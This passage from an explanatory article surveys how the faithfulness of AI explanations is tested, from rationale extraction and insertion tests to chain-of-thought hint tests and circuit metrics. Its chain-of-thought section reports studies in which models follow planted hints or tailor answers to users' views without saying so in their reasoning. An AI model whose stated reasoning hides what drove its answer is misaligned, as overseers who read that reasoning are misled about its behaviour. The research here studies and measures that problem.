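Faithfulness by construction doesn't explain why the system chose those words. Jain and colleagues state that the scores behind the selection need not be faithful to anything, since they are only used to produce an extract. This gap matters because the first classifier has read the whole text, so the choice of words can carry information that the words themselves lack. If an extractor returned "the" from every positive review and "a" from every negative one, the final classifier would learn the code and predict perfectly. The rationale would be faithful by construction, but a reader would learn nothing about what made the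 review positive.

The guarantee also applies only to the new classifier, so a company that wants to explain a model it already uses would instead get a different model with explanations attached from FRESH. That model may be less accurate. In ERASER's tests, a classifier that read whole film reviews had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.970, against 0.914 for Lei and colleagues' system. On FEVER the figures were 0.870 and 0.719, but another two-stage system that predicted from extracted sentences reached 0.877, so accuracy does not always fall.

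### Explanations in sentences

A free-text rationale can contain words that appear nowhere in the input, so there may be nothing to delete from the input to test it. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) instead inserted text that changed the model's answer, then checked whether the explanation mentioned that text.

In one case, a model had to judge whether a description of a man in a black suit, playing in a symphony, supported the statement "A tall person in a suit." It answered "neutral", meaning that the description neither supports nor contradicts the statement, and explained that not all men are tall. When the researchers changed "a suit" to "a blue suit", the answer changed to "contradiction" and the explanation became "A man is not a tall person." The test counts this explanation as unfaithful because it doesn't mention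 "blue", the only word that was added.

Atanasova and colleagues trained a second model to propose insertions, trying four candidates at each of four positions, and also tried random adjectives and adverbs. The explainers were all versions of T5-base, a small model by today's standards. In the worst case for each dataset, the search found an unfaithful explanation for 37% of inputs on the sentence-comparison task above, 52% on a task of spotting nonsensical sentences and 59% on commonsense questions. An input counts as a failure if just one of the many insertions yields an unfaithful explanation, and the researchers warn against reading these figures as overall rates of unfaithfulness.

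The researchers also tested sufficiency on free-text explanations, by rebuilding an input from the reasons in the explanation. One explanation was that people talking does not mean they are having a chat. Given "People are talking" as the description and "They are having a chat" as the statement, the same model answered that the statement follows, so its stated reason did not lead to its stated answer. The test only works when explanations follow a predictable pattern. On the sentence-comparison task, the researchers could rebuild an input for 39% to 45% of cases. On the nonsense-spotting task, where they could always do so, 23% to 40% of explanations failed.

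Just as a rationale can include every word, an explanation can repeat the whole input and so mention every insertion. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can get a perfect score on the insertion test even if its explanations contain no information about what mattered. The remedy is to check whether explanations mention the insertions that changed the answer more often than those that didn't. One version measures the correlation between two yes-or-no variables, whether the insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it, and gives no credit for repeating the input.

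That correlation also depends on how often insertions change the model's answer. Suppose a model's explanations mention 80% of the insertions that change its answer and 30% of the others. If half of all insertions change the answer, the correlation is 0.50. If only 5% do, it falls to 0.23, although the explanations are just as good. This matters in practice because random insertions rarely change answers. Siegel and colleagues therefore propose a measure that uses the two rates directly and combines them over several levels of detail. They get these levels by asking the model for more concise or more comprehensive explanations.

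They tested 75 models with up to 72 billion parameters, and the larger and more capable ones were more faithful on every measure. Large models still give some unfaithful explanations. Given the premise that a man was sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct assigned a 99.8% probability to "neutral" for the statement that he was outdoors. When "building" was changed to "greyish building", it assigned 93.8% to "entailment", meaning that the statement follows from the premise. Its explanation, that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, doesn't account for the change, because the man was sweeping before the edit too.

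*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) extends the idea of testing an explanation by editing the input. The model itself writes an edit meant to change its answer, and the edit is faithful if the answer does change. A separate score is higher for edits that keep more of the original, since a complete rewrite could change almost any answer.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judge an explanation by whether it helps predict the effect of a new edit. Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, misstated the output range of a short function in 26 of 30 attempts. An AI agent investigating the error guessed that the parameter names "max" and "min" were misleading the model. After the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 attempts. Karvonen and colleagues describe such explanations as claims about the model's behaviour,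 not its internal computation. Their test is close to perturbation fidelity, except that the explanation is a sentence instead of a number. Three tools that read a model's internal activations did not help an AI agent predict the effects of edits any better than it could from the transcript alone.

### Chains of thought and planted hints

A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before it answers, so the answer may depend on it. Siegel and colleagues distinguish *explanatory* faithfulness, meaning that the text reflects how the model decided, from *causal* faithfulness, meaning that the answer depends on the text. An explanation written after the answer can have only the explanatory kind.

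Most tests of chains of thought add a hint to the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example, a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues reordered the multiple-choice options in prompts to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 so that the correct one was always in the same position. The models often chose wrong answers that fit the pattern, which cut accuracy by as much as 36%, and their reasoning never mentioned the pattern.

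The version now in common use has four steps, described here as in Young (2026), *Lie to Me*:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a sentence attributing that option to a Stanford professor.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Have a judge, usually another language model, decide whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

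The faithfulness rate is the share of cases in which the model's explanation mentions the hint's influence. It counts only cases where the model switched its answer after being given the hint, because otherwise there is no influence to report.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1, which was trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, with DeepSeek-V3, which was built on the same base model without that training. When the professor's opinion changed the model's answer, R1 described the influence 59% of the time and V3 7% of the time. The judge required an indication that the model would otherwise have chosen differently, so merely repeating the hint did not count. Models also switch answers for no apparent reason around 1% to 5% of the time, compared with 10% to 30% when given the hints, so a few of the counted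 switches probably had nothing to do with the hint.

Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint, and the models switched their answers 10,276 times. The rate at which they acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size did not predict it. Models were least likely to acknowledge a hint about their own supposed earlier answer (35.5%) and most likely to acknowledge one that came from unauthorised access to the answer key (79.4%).

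These rates depend heavily on the judge. With Claude Sonnet 4 judging whether the reasoning relied on the hint, Young's overall rate was 69.7%. A second procedure, which accepted keywords such as "professor said" and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models, gave 82.6% on the same texts. For the professor hint alone, the two rates were 53.9% and 97.3%. Published rates for DeepSeek-R1 also vary, so a figure is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it. They include 39% (from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues), 59% (Chua and Evans, for the professor hint) and 74.8% (Young). Young attributes the difference between 39% and 74.8% to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

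The measured rate of acknowledgement also depends on whether researchers check the reasoning text or the final answer. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts in Young's experiment mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

Mentioning a hint is also different from admitting to following it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with a sign of the user's politics or other leanings. Among answers that followed the user's preference, they counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. Every model did so less often when the same text came from a tool than when it was in the user's message, with a gap of 0.08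 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. Every model also did so less often when it had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails, than when a summary stated it. Hint tests usually put a plain hint in the user's message, the condition that gave the highest rates here, so they may overstate how often models that work with documents and tools admit to following a hint.

### Whether an omission makes a text unfaithful

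Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a short text cannot include everything in a large computation, so a missing hint may show only that the text is incomplete. Their hint tests on three small models flagged at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful, and they then applied other tests to the flagged texts.

In one test, they replaced the chain of thought with three dots, which changed the answer for more than 20% of the flagged texts in many settings and for 60% in one. In another, they trained the model to forget individual reasoning steps. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the flagged texts that they could test this way contained a step whose removal changed the answer. They also sampled many chains of thought for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned the hint was close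 to 90% for Gemma-3-4B but below 50% for the other two models. Extra samples made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or in a pattern of black squares.

The objection is right that failing to mention a hint proves little by itself about the rest of the text. But the three-dots test measures causal faithfulness, and a made-up argument can pass it. If a model picks an option because the professor suggested it, then writes a false historical case for that option, deleting the case may well change the answer, even though the case misstates why the model chose it. The sampling result is also less reassuring than it seems, since a user normally reads one chain of thought, not sixteen. And by Zaman and Srivastava's own reasoning, the metadata and black-square hints look like cases of real unfaithfulness, because taking more samples did not get the model to mention them.

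Barez and colleagues set out four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Each step must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning, the text must disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. They agree that a chain of thought need not describe every internal operation. The disagreement is therefore about which causes are critical, and a hint that changes the answer is hard to exclude. Their soundness condition is less convincing because, as they concede, a model may reason badly, and an accurate report of its reasoning would then be unsound.

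They also found that 217 of 1,000 papers on chains of thought from April 2024 to June 2025 relied on the text as a true account of the model's computation, for example to diagnose errors or to argue that a system was safe, without addressing whether it was one. Among medical AI papers, 14 of 35 did so. GPT-4o assigned these labels from excerpts, so the exact shares are uncertain.

### What sentences require that selected words do not

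Researchers can test a rationale made of input words without interpreting it, by deleting or keeping the words and measuring the model's probability. When the rationale is a sentence, someone has to decide what it claims, and the gap between Young's two classifiers shows how much that decision can change the result. Testing a sentence also assumes that a sentence can truthfully describe what caused a network's output, an assumption that deleting words doesn't require.

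Hint and insertion tests also check only for the cause that the researcher planted. A chain of thought that mentions following the professor would count as faithful even if it left out every other influence. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that an inserted word might instead change the answer by shifting the model's focus to another part of the input. An explanation that named that part would be accurate but fail the test. Comprehensiveness doesn't require knowing a cause in advance, because it measures the evidence that remains after the named words are removed. Some researchers now compare chains of thought with circuits traced inside the model, which could reveal causes that nobody planted.

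A chain of thought can look like a FRESH extract, a short text that stands between the input and the answer. But FRESH's final classifier receives only the extract, whereas a language model still has the full question, including any hint, when it writes its answer, so the answer need not depend on the written steps. Young describes a method called Faithful CoT that makes the answer depend on them by having the model translate the question into a program, which ordinary software then runs to produce the answer. This doesn't explain why the model wrote that program, just as FRESH doesn't explain why its extractor chose its words, and the method works only for questions that can be turned into code.

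## Mechanistic interpretability: the circuit should do the task without the rest of the model

Deleting a word can show that a model's answer depended on it, and planting a hint can show that the model followed it, but neither experiment shows what the network did with the information. To find out, researchers in mechanistic interpretability apply the deletion test inside the network. They disable every component except those included in the explanation and check whether the model can still do the task.

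### The network as a graph

In a transformer, attention heads and MLPs (blocks that process each word position separately) communicate through a running total called the residual stream. Each component adds its output to this total, so its input is the sum of the outputs of all the components before it. Researchers can therefore draw the network as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output feeds into another's input. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a subgraph that connects the input words to the output.

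To run a circuit on its own, Hanna and colleagues use two prompts. The clean prompt might be "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", and the corrupted prompt "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". They run the model on the clean prompt, but every edge outside the circuit carries the activation it had on the corrupted prompt. The input to a component $v$ is then

$$\sum_{u} \left[ i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \right]$$

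Here $z_u$ is the output of the earlier component $u$ during the test, $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise. If the circuit includes every edge, this is the ordinary model, and if it includes none, the model behaves as if it had received only the corrupted prompt. The circuit is faithful if the output still favors "are" about as strongly as it does in the ordinary model.

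### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2 small set the pattern for this kind of test, and researchers still use its task, indirect object identification (IOI), as a benchmark. They made the prompts, such as the one in which John gives Mary a drink, by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects.

Wang and colleagues measured performance with the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name ("Mary") minus the logit of the wrong one ("John"). A logit is the raw score a network gives a word before converting the scores into probabilities. Over 100,000 prompts the difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gave the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time. The average probability of the right name was only 49% because other words could also come next,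 but those words don't affect the logit difference.

The researchers found the circuit by working backwards from the output. They replaced one head's direct contribution to the output with its value on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and checked whether the logit difference fell. A few heads in the last layers had a large effect, and three of these copied names from earlier in the sentence. The researchers then used the same method to find heads that influenced those three, and continued back towards the input. They also found two heads that lowered the score of the right name. They speculate that these "negative" heads make the model less confident, which would reduce its penalty in training when it was wrong.

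The final test kept the 26 heads of the circuit, each only at the word positions where it does its job, and ablated all the other heads. What remained was 1.1% of all combinations of head and position. The logit difference was 0.46 lower than the full model's, so the circuit recovered 87% of the performance:

$$\frac{F(C)}{F(M)} = \frac{3.10}{3.56} \approx 0.87$$

$F(M)$ is the average logit difference of the full model and $F(C)$ that of the circuit.

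The 87% is the performance of 26 attention heads plus every MLP in the network, because Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs intact when they measured it. When they disabled every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

### Why one criterion was not enough

Wang and colleagues tested faithfulness by measuring the gap between the model and the circuit, $|F(M) - F(C)|$. They thought this test was insufficient because when they ablated all three name-copying heads, eight backup heads took over and the logit difference fell by only 5%. A circuit can therefore do the task while leaving out other parts of the model that can do it.

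Suppose a model contains two separate circuits and answers correctly if either one works. Each circuit would pass the faithfulness test alone, but an explanation that named only one would leave out half of what the model uses. Wang and colleagues therefore added a second criterion, completeness. The circuit should still resemble the model after someone removes the same components from both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, this incompleteness score should be small:

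$$\left| F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \right|$$

In the two-circuit example, let $K$ be the entire circuit named in the explanation. Removing $K$ leaves nothing of the explanation, but the model still answers correctly with its other circuit, so the score is large.

The third criterion, minimality, tests whether the circuit contains unnecessary components. For each component $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ of other components for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large, meaning that $v$ matters once $K$ is removed. If $K$ were not removed, a backup head would look unnecessary, because the heads it backs up would still be working. Every head in the IOI circuit passed, although removing some of them changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

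Completeness was harder to establish, and Wang and colleagues could check only a sample of the roughly 67 million subsets of the circuit's 26 heads. Random subsets and whole groups of similar heads gave small incompleteness scores, but a search for bad cases produced a score of 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference. The subsets it found mostly mixed heads from different groups and had no obvious interpretation. The researchers concluded that their circuit failed the hardest tests.

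They also compared it with a simpler circuit that left out the backup and negative heads. The simpler circuit's faithfulness gap was 0.1, against 0.46 for the fuller one, so faithfulness alone would have favoured the less complete explanation. Random removals showed the difference, because the model kept working where the simpler circuit failed. But both circuits did about equally badly under the adversarial search.

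Later researchers use "completeness" for a test that takes less compute. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) ablate the circuit, leave the rest of the model running, and measure how much of the task the remainder can do, which is ideally zero. This is the special case of Wang and colleagues' test in which $K$ is the whole circuit. It would detect the missing half of the two-circuit model, but it checks only one subset, while the original criterion covers every subset.

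### The case for the standard

The main advantage of this standard is that intervening inside the network rules out far more possible computations than a saliency map does. A saliency map can correctly identify which words mattered and still be compatible with many different computations. When a circuit contains 1% of the edges, the other 99% carry information from a prompt with a different answer, and the output still has to be correct. Random subgraphs almost never pass this test. The test also runs on the original network, whereas some other methods study a more readable substitute trained to imitate it.

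Hanna and colleagues argue that faithfulness "is what justifies studying circuits" in place of the full model. People can work out what each of 26 heads does, which is much harder for a whole network. But if the 26 heads cannot do the task on their own, studying them may reveal little about how the model does it.

Wang and colleagues also used what they learned from the circuit to predict a mistake. In their account, the model finds the wrong name by detecting that it appears twice, so they inserted a short sentence about Mary's good day in the middle of the prompt, which made the right name appear twice as well. The share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23%. When the extra sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the share was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without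 the circuit.

### Resembling a known circuit is not enough

Testing each of GPT-2 small's edges separately is slow, and larger models have far more of them. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each edge's activation by a gradient, the rate at which small changes in that activation affect the output. The estimate can be badly wrong if the gradient is near zero at the original input but fully replacing the activation would change the output a lot.

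Hanna and colleagues fixed this with a technique from feature attribution. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input, as integrated gradients does for pixels or words:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

Here $L$ is a loss that rises as the model does worse on the task, and $\nabla_v L$ is its gradient with respect to the input of component $v$. Inside the sum, $z$ and $z'$ are the numerical encodings of the clean and corrupted prompts. Five steps ($m = 5$) were enough. The researchers then built circuits from the highest-scoring edges.

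EAP had done well in earlier work, which judged it by how many components its circuits shared with circuits found by hand. Hanna and colleagues ran the circuits instead. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits recovered none of the model's performance until they contained 1,000 edges. EAP had given a low score to an edge the task requires, the one from the input words to the first MLP. EAP-IG's circuits matched or beat EAP's on all six tasks, though on IOI both levelled off at about 0.6 of the model's performance, while circuits built by testing each edge directly exceeded 0.8.

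They also ran circuits on each other's tasks. One circuit completed prompts like "Tirana, the capital of", and another completed prompts like "diamonds, and other" with a category (gems). The two shared 58% of their combined components. The category circuit recovered 0.61 of the performance on capitals, but the capitals circuit recovered only 0.2 on categories. The category circuit was larger, which probably helped. Over all pairs of tasks, overlap and faithfulness were strongly correlated (0.86), mostly because circuits with almost nothing in common failed on each other's tasks and near-identical ones succeeded. For pairs with intermediate overlap, the amount of overlap predicted little about faithfulness.

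Circuits that look different can also behave alike. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five Pythia models, using prompts made of rarer or more common words. The circuits looked different, as if the models handled rare words differently from common ones, but circuits found with one set of words worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges that most circuits shared recovered at least 99% of the performance. Whether two circuits behave alike therefore has to be tested by running them, not judged from how similar they look.

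The results also depend on how researchers run the tests. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, not just the connections that the method selected. On the copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, because the extra connections contribute to the score even though they are not part of the circuit.

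### Ways to score a circuit

Wang and colleagues' 87% compares the scores of two names. Another common measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the probabilities of every possible next word:

$$\text{KL}(p_M \,\|\, p_C) = \sum_{y} p_M(y) \log \frac{p_M(y)}{p_C(y)}$$

$p_M(y)$ is the probability that the full model gives to word $y$, and $p_C(y)$ is the probability that the circuit gives to it. The measure is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit. ACDC, a method that Bayat Makou and colleagues used, goes through edges one at a time and removes an edge if doing so changes the output by less than a chosen threshold on this measure.

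The two measures can give conflicting results. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.60, "John" 0.03 and everything else 0.37, while the circuit gives 0.20, 0.01 and 0.79. "Mary" is 20 times as probable as "John" in both cases, so the circuit recovers 100% of the logit difference. But the circuit gives "Mary" only a third of the probability that the full model does, and the KL divergence is at least 0.41, the value when all the other words are grouped together. For comparison, the circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues used to set their thresholds had divergences between 0.24 and 0.50.

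A third measure, from Marks and colleagues, is now the most common. It subtracts the score of the "empty circuit", in which the researcher ablates everything:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is the task score, such as a logit difference. A faithfulness of 0 means that the circuit scores the same as the empty circuit, and 1 means that it matches the full model. A circuit can score 0.5 and still be unable to do the task. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 in favour of "are", and the empty circuit has −4 because the corrupted prompt pushes it towards "is". A circuit with no preference between the two has a logit difference of 0, so its faithfulness is (0 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.5.

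### Performing well or matching the model

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in the interpretability benchmark *MIB*, observe that researchers often define faithfulness ad hoc and use it for two different goals. Some want to find the components that help the model do the task, while others want every component that affects the output, including those that make it worse. IOI's negative heads belong in the circuit only under the second goal.

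Mueller and colleagues split the measure in two. Both parts use the ratio $f$, calculated for circuits of many sizes, where $C_k$ is the circuit that contains a fraction $k$ of the network's edges:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left| 1 - f(C_k) \right| dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well circuits do the task, and higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far circuits depart from the full model in either direction, and 0 is best. If one method's circuits score exactly 1 at every size, its CPR is 1 and its CMD is 0. If another's score 1.5 over half the range of sizes and 0.5 over the other half, its CPR is also 1 but its CMD is 0.5. A circuit that outperforms the model improves CPR but worsens CMD, so CMD is the better measure for explaining the model's mistakes as well as its successes.

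Using several sizes removes the need to choose an arbitrary cut-off, but it gives most of the weight to large circuits. The benchmark tests sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and the two largest are 50% and 100%. A method whose circuits recovered nothing until they contained the whole network would get a CMD of 0.75, and random circuits do score between 0.68 and 0.75. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with up to 1% of the edges and everything from 2% upwards would get about 0.014, which is close to perfect. A good CMD is therefore weak evidence about small circuits, which are the ones people can study.

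In the benchmark's first results, EAP-IG did best on average on both measures. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition that used the same tests, in which three teams submitted eight methods. One team combined the scores of several existing methods. Another discarded edges that helped the model on some samples of the data and hurt it on others. The third scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. The table shows results for the IOI task.

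| Method | GPT-2 small: CMD | GPT-2 small: CPR | Qwen-2.5 0.5B: CMD | Qwen-2.5 0.5B: CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 1.63 |
| Combined scores (four methods) | 0.03 | 2.43 | 0.02 | 1.88 |
| Discarding unstable edges | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.01 | 1.71 |
| Whole paths | 0.02 | 2.24 | 0.57 | 0.35 |

The combined method usually scored best on CPR, and the method that discarded unstable edges did well on CMD. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly best. Scoring whole paths worked well on GPT-2 small but poorly on Qwen.

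The two columns for a model cannot describe the same circuits. If the average distance from 1 is 0.03, the average must lie between 0.97 and 1.03, yet EAP-IG's CPR on GPT-2 small is 1.85. Each method must have selected different edges for the two tests. Hanna and colleagues describe how this can happen. Choosing only the edges with the highest positive scores gives a better-performing circuit, but it leaves out edges that matter because they lower the model's performance. The circuit a method finds for a task therefore depends on which kind of faithfulness the researcher wants.

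The ranking also depends on how researchers build circuits from the scores. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that, in models with more than 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%. They attribute this to choosing edges independently, since the chosen edges may not connect the input to the output. Hanna and colleagues had used a step-by-step search because it gave more faithful circuits than taking the highest-scoring edges.

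### Scores above 100% and below zero

A ratio meant to give the share of performance recovered can fall below 0 or above 1. A circuit that leaves out components that lower the model's performance, such as the negative heads, can beat the full model and score above 1. A circuit scores below 0 if it prefers the wrong answer more strongly than the empty circuit does. The ratio can also fall outside the range if its denominator is tiny or has the wrong sign.

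Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, show how common this becomes outside specially built tasks. They look for a circuit that explains a model's answer to a single question. The table shows circuits from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for three marketing questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The task score is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. Recalculating the ratios from these rounded scores gives slightly different values.

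| Question | Full model | Corrupted prompt | Circuit | Ratio $f$ | Bounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

On question 1, the full model did badly and the circuit did better, and the small gap between the model's performance on the clean and corrupted prompts magnified the difference. On question 2, the model did better on the corrupted prompt than on the clean one, which made the denominator negative, so the circuit scored above 1 despite doing worse than the model. On question 3, the circuit favoured the wrong options.

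Wu and Barez propose a bounded score, normalised deviation faithfulness, where $L$ is the task score and $L(M')$ is the full model's score on the corrupted prompt:

$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\left( \left| \frac{L(M) - L(C)}{L(M) - L(M')} \right|,\; 1 \right)$$

This score treats overshooting and undershooting alike, as CMD does, and stays between 0 and 1, but it loses detail. Questions 1 and 3 both score zero, although one circuit did better than the model and the other got the question badly wrong. Wu and Barez used this score with a method that samples many candidate circuits, and found circuits with 1.3% of the model's edges (about 5,000) that recovered around 60% of its performance on an average MMLU question.

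Averages can hide individual scores far above 100%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the IOI circuit prompt by prompt. On a few prompts it "recovered" tens of thousands of percent of the full model's logit difference, presumably because the full model barely preferred either name. Averaging the per-prompt percentages gave much higher figures than averaging the logit differences first, as Wang and colleagues had done. The 87% also changes with the ablation method. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

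### How much is enough

Nobody has established what score a circuit needs to be called faithful. Hanna and colleagues set their own target of at least 85% of the model's performance with 1–2% of its edges. Researchers who use KL divergence choose a threshold for each model by weighing circuit size against divergence.

The scores of published circuits built from sparse features are the clearest sign that no minimum faithfulness score is enforced. Attention heads and neurons often do several unrelated jobs, so Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of many features, few of them active at a time. People find these features much easier to interpret. The circuit that the team labelled by hand explains how Pythia-70M, a small language model, chooses the verb after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like". It has 86 nodes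 and a faithfulness of 0.21. The team had set a high threshold for including features to keep the number manageable. Elsewhere in the study, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, averaged over four types of sentence.

These scores are also generous in some respects. Marks and colleagues left the network's first layers intact, and their circuits can include "error" nodes, which hold the uninterpretable part of an activation that the features don't capture. Removing the errors from the residual stream severely damaged performance. *RelP* (2025) reports a way of scoring components that gives more faithful feature circuits than integrated gradients when the circuits leave out the attention and MLP errors.

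Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied sentences that mislead readers, such as those that begin "After the politician signed the bill", where "the bill" may be what he signed or the start of a new clause. For two types of sentence, their Pythia-70M circuits scored 0.20 with 155 features and 3.48 with 65. They think the second circuit missed many features that favour the more obvious reading. The scores for Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, were 0.07 and 0.23. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features for Pythia and more than a thousand for Gemma, too many to label by hand.

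Hanna and Mueller say they cannot claim to have described the full mechanism. Changing the features they had interpreted reversed the model's preferred reading, while changing random features did not. This supports the claim that the interpreted features influence how the model reads the sentence, but not the stronger claim that Wang and colleagues made for their 26 heads, that the circuit can do most of the task without the other heads.

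## The three standards applied to one small model

All three fields remove something and measure how the score changes, but they remove different things and look for different results. The table compares their main tests.

| Test | Explains | The researcher removes | The researcher measures | Good result | Claim about the network's interior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity (attribution) | One output on one input | Chosen sets of input features | Squared gap between the predicted and actual change in the model score | Low | None |
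| Faithfulness correlation (attribution) | One output on one input | Random sets of features, all the same size | Correlation between summed attributions and score drops | High | None |
| Comprehensiveness (rationales) | One prediction on one text | The rationale | Drop in the model score | High | None |
| Sufficiency (rationales) | One prediction on one text | Everything except the rationale | Drop in the model score | Low | None |
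| Circuit faithfulness | Performance on a family of prompts | Everything outside the circuit | Share of the task score that remains | Close to 1 | The circuit can do the task without the rest |
| Circuit completeness | Performance on a family of prompts | The circuit | Share of the task score that remains | Close to 0 | The rest cannot do the task without the circuit |

The table omits the hint tests for chains of thought, which add something to the input instead of removing it.

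Circuit faithfulness is the sufficiency test applied to a network's internal components rather than its input. It does not test comprehensiveness, so a faithful circuit has passed only one of the two tests used for rationales.

The scales run in opposite directions because sufficiency is the amount of the score lost and circuit faithfulness is the share kept. If a researcher removes things in the same way for both tests, and uses the same model score, one number converts into the other:

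$$\text{circuit faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{\text{sufficiency}}{f(x) - f(\emptyset)} \qquad\quad \text{circuit completeness} = 1 - \frac{\text{comprehensiveness}}{f(x) - f(\emptyset)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the intact model's score and $f(\emptyset)$ is its score with everything removed. Published figures are rarely this easy to convert, because circuit researchers usually average a logit difference over many prompts, while DeYoung and colleagues use the probability of one class on one text.

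### What "completeness" means in each field

An attribution is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* lists two other names for this property, "summation to delta" and, in game theory, "efficiency".

Circuit researchers use "completeness" for something unrelated, namely whether the circuit leaves out parts of the model that could also do the task, and they no longer measure it only as Wang and colleagues did. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the measure in the last row of the table, on which a perfect circuit scores 0. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports the probability of the model's predicted word after circuit ablation as a fraction of its original probability, so 0.2 means a fivefold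 cut and lower is again better. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how far the model's output moves when the circuit is removed, so higher is better.

Shanklin and colleagues point out that some researchers also use "completeness" as a synonym for faithfulness. A completeness score of 0 could therefore mean an ideal circuit or a useless one, depending on the paper's definition.

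### Rationales: the two tests choose different words

A model small enough to check by hand makes the differences between the standards easier to see. Suppose a classifier looks for three words in a film review. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be 1 if the review contains "great", "love" and "funny" respectively, and 0 if not. The probability of a positive label is

$$f = 0.2 + 0.5\max(a, b) + 0.3\,c$$

Either "great" or "love" adds 0.5 to the score, and having both adds nothing more. The review contains all three words, so its score is 1.0. Removing a word means setting its value to 0.

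| Rationale | Score without it | Score with only it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| funny | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| great, love | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| great, funny | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
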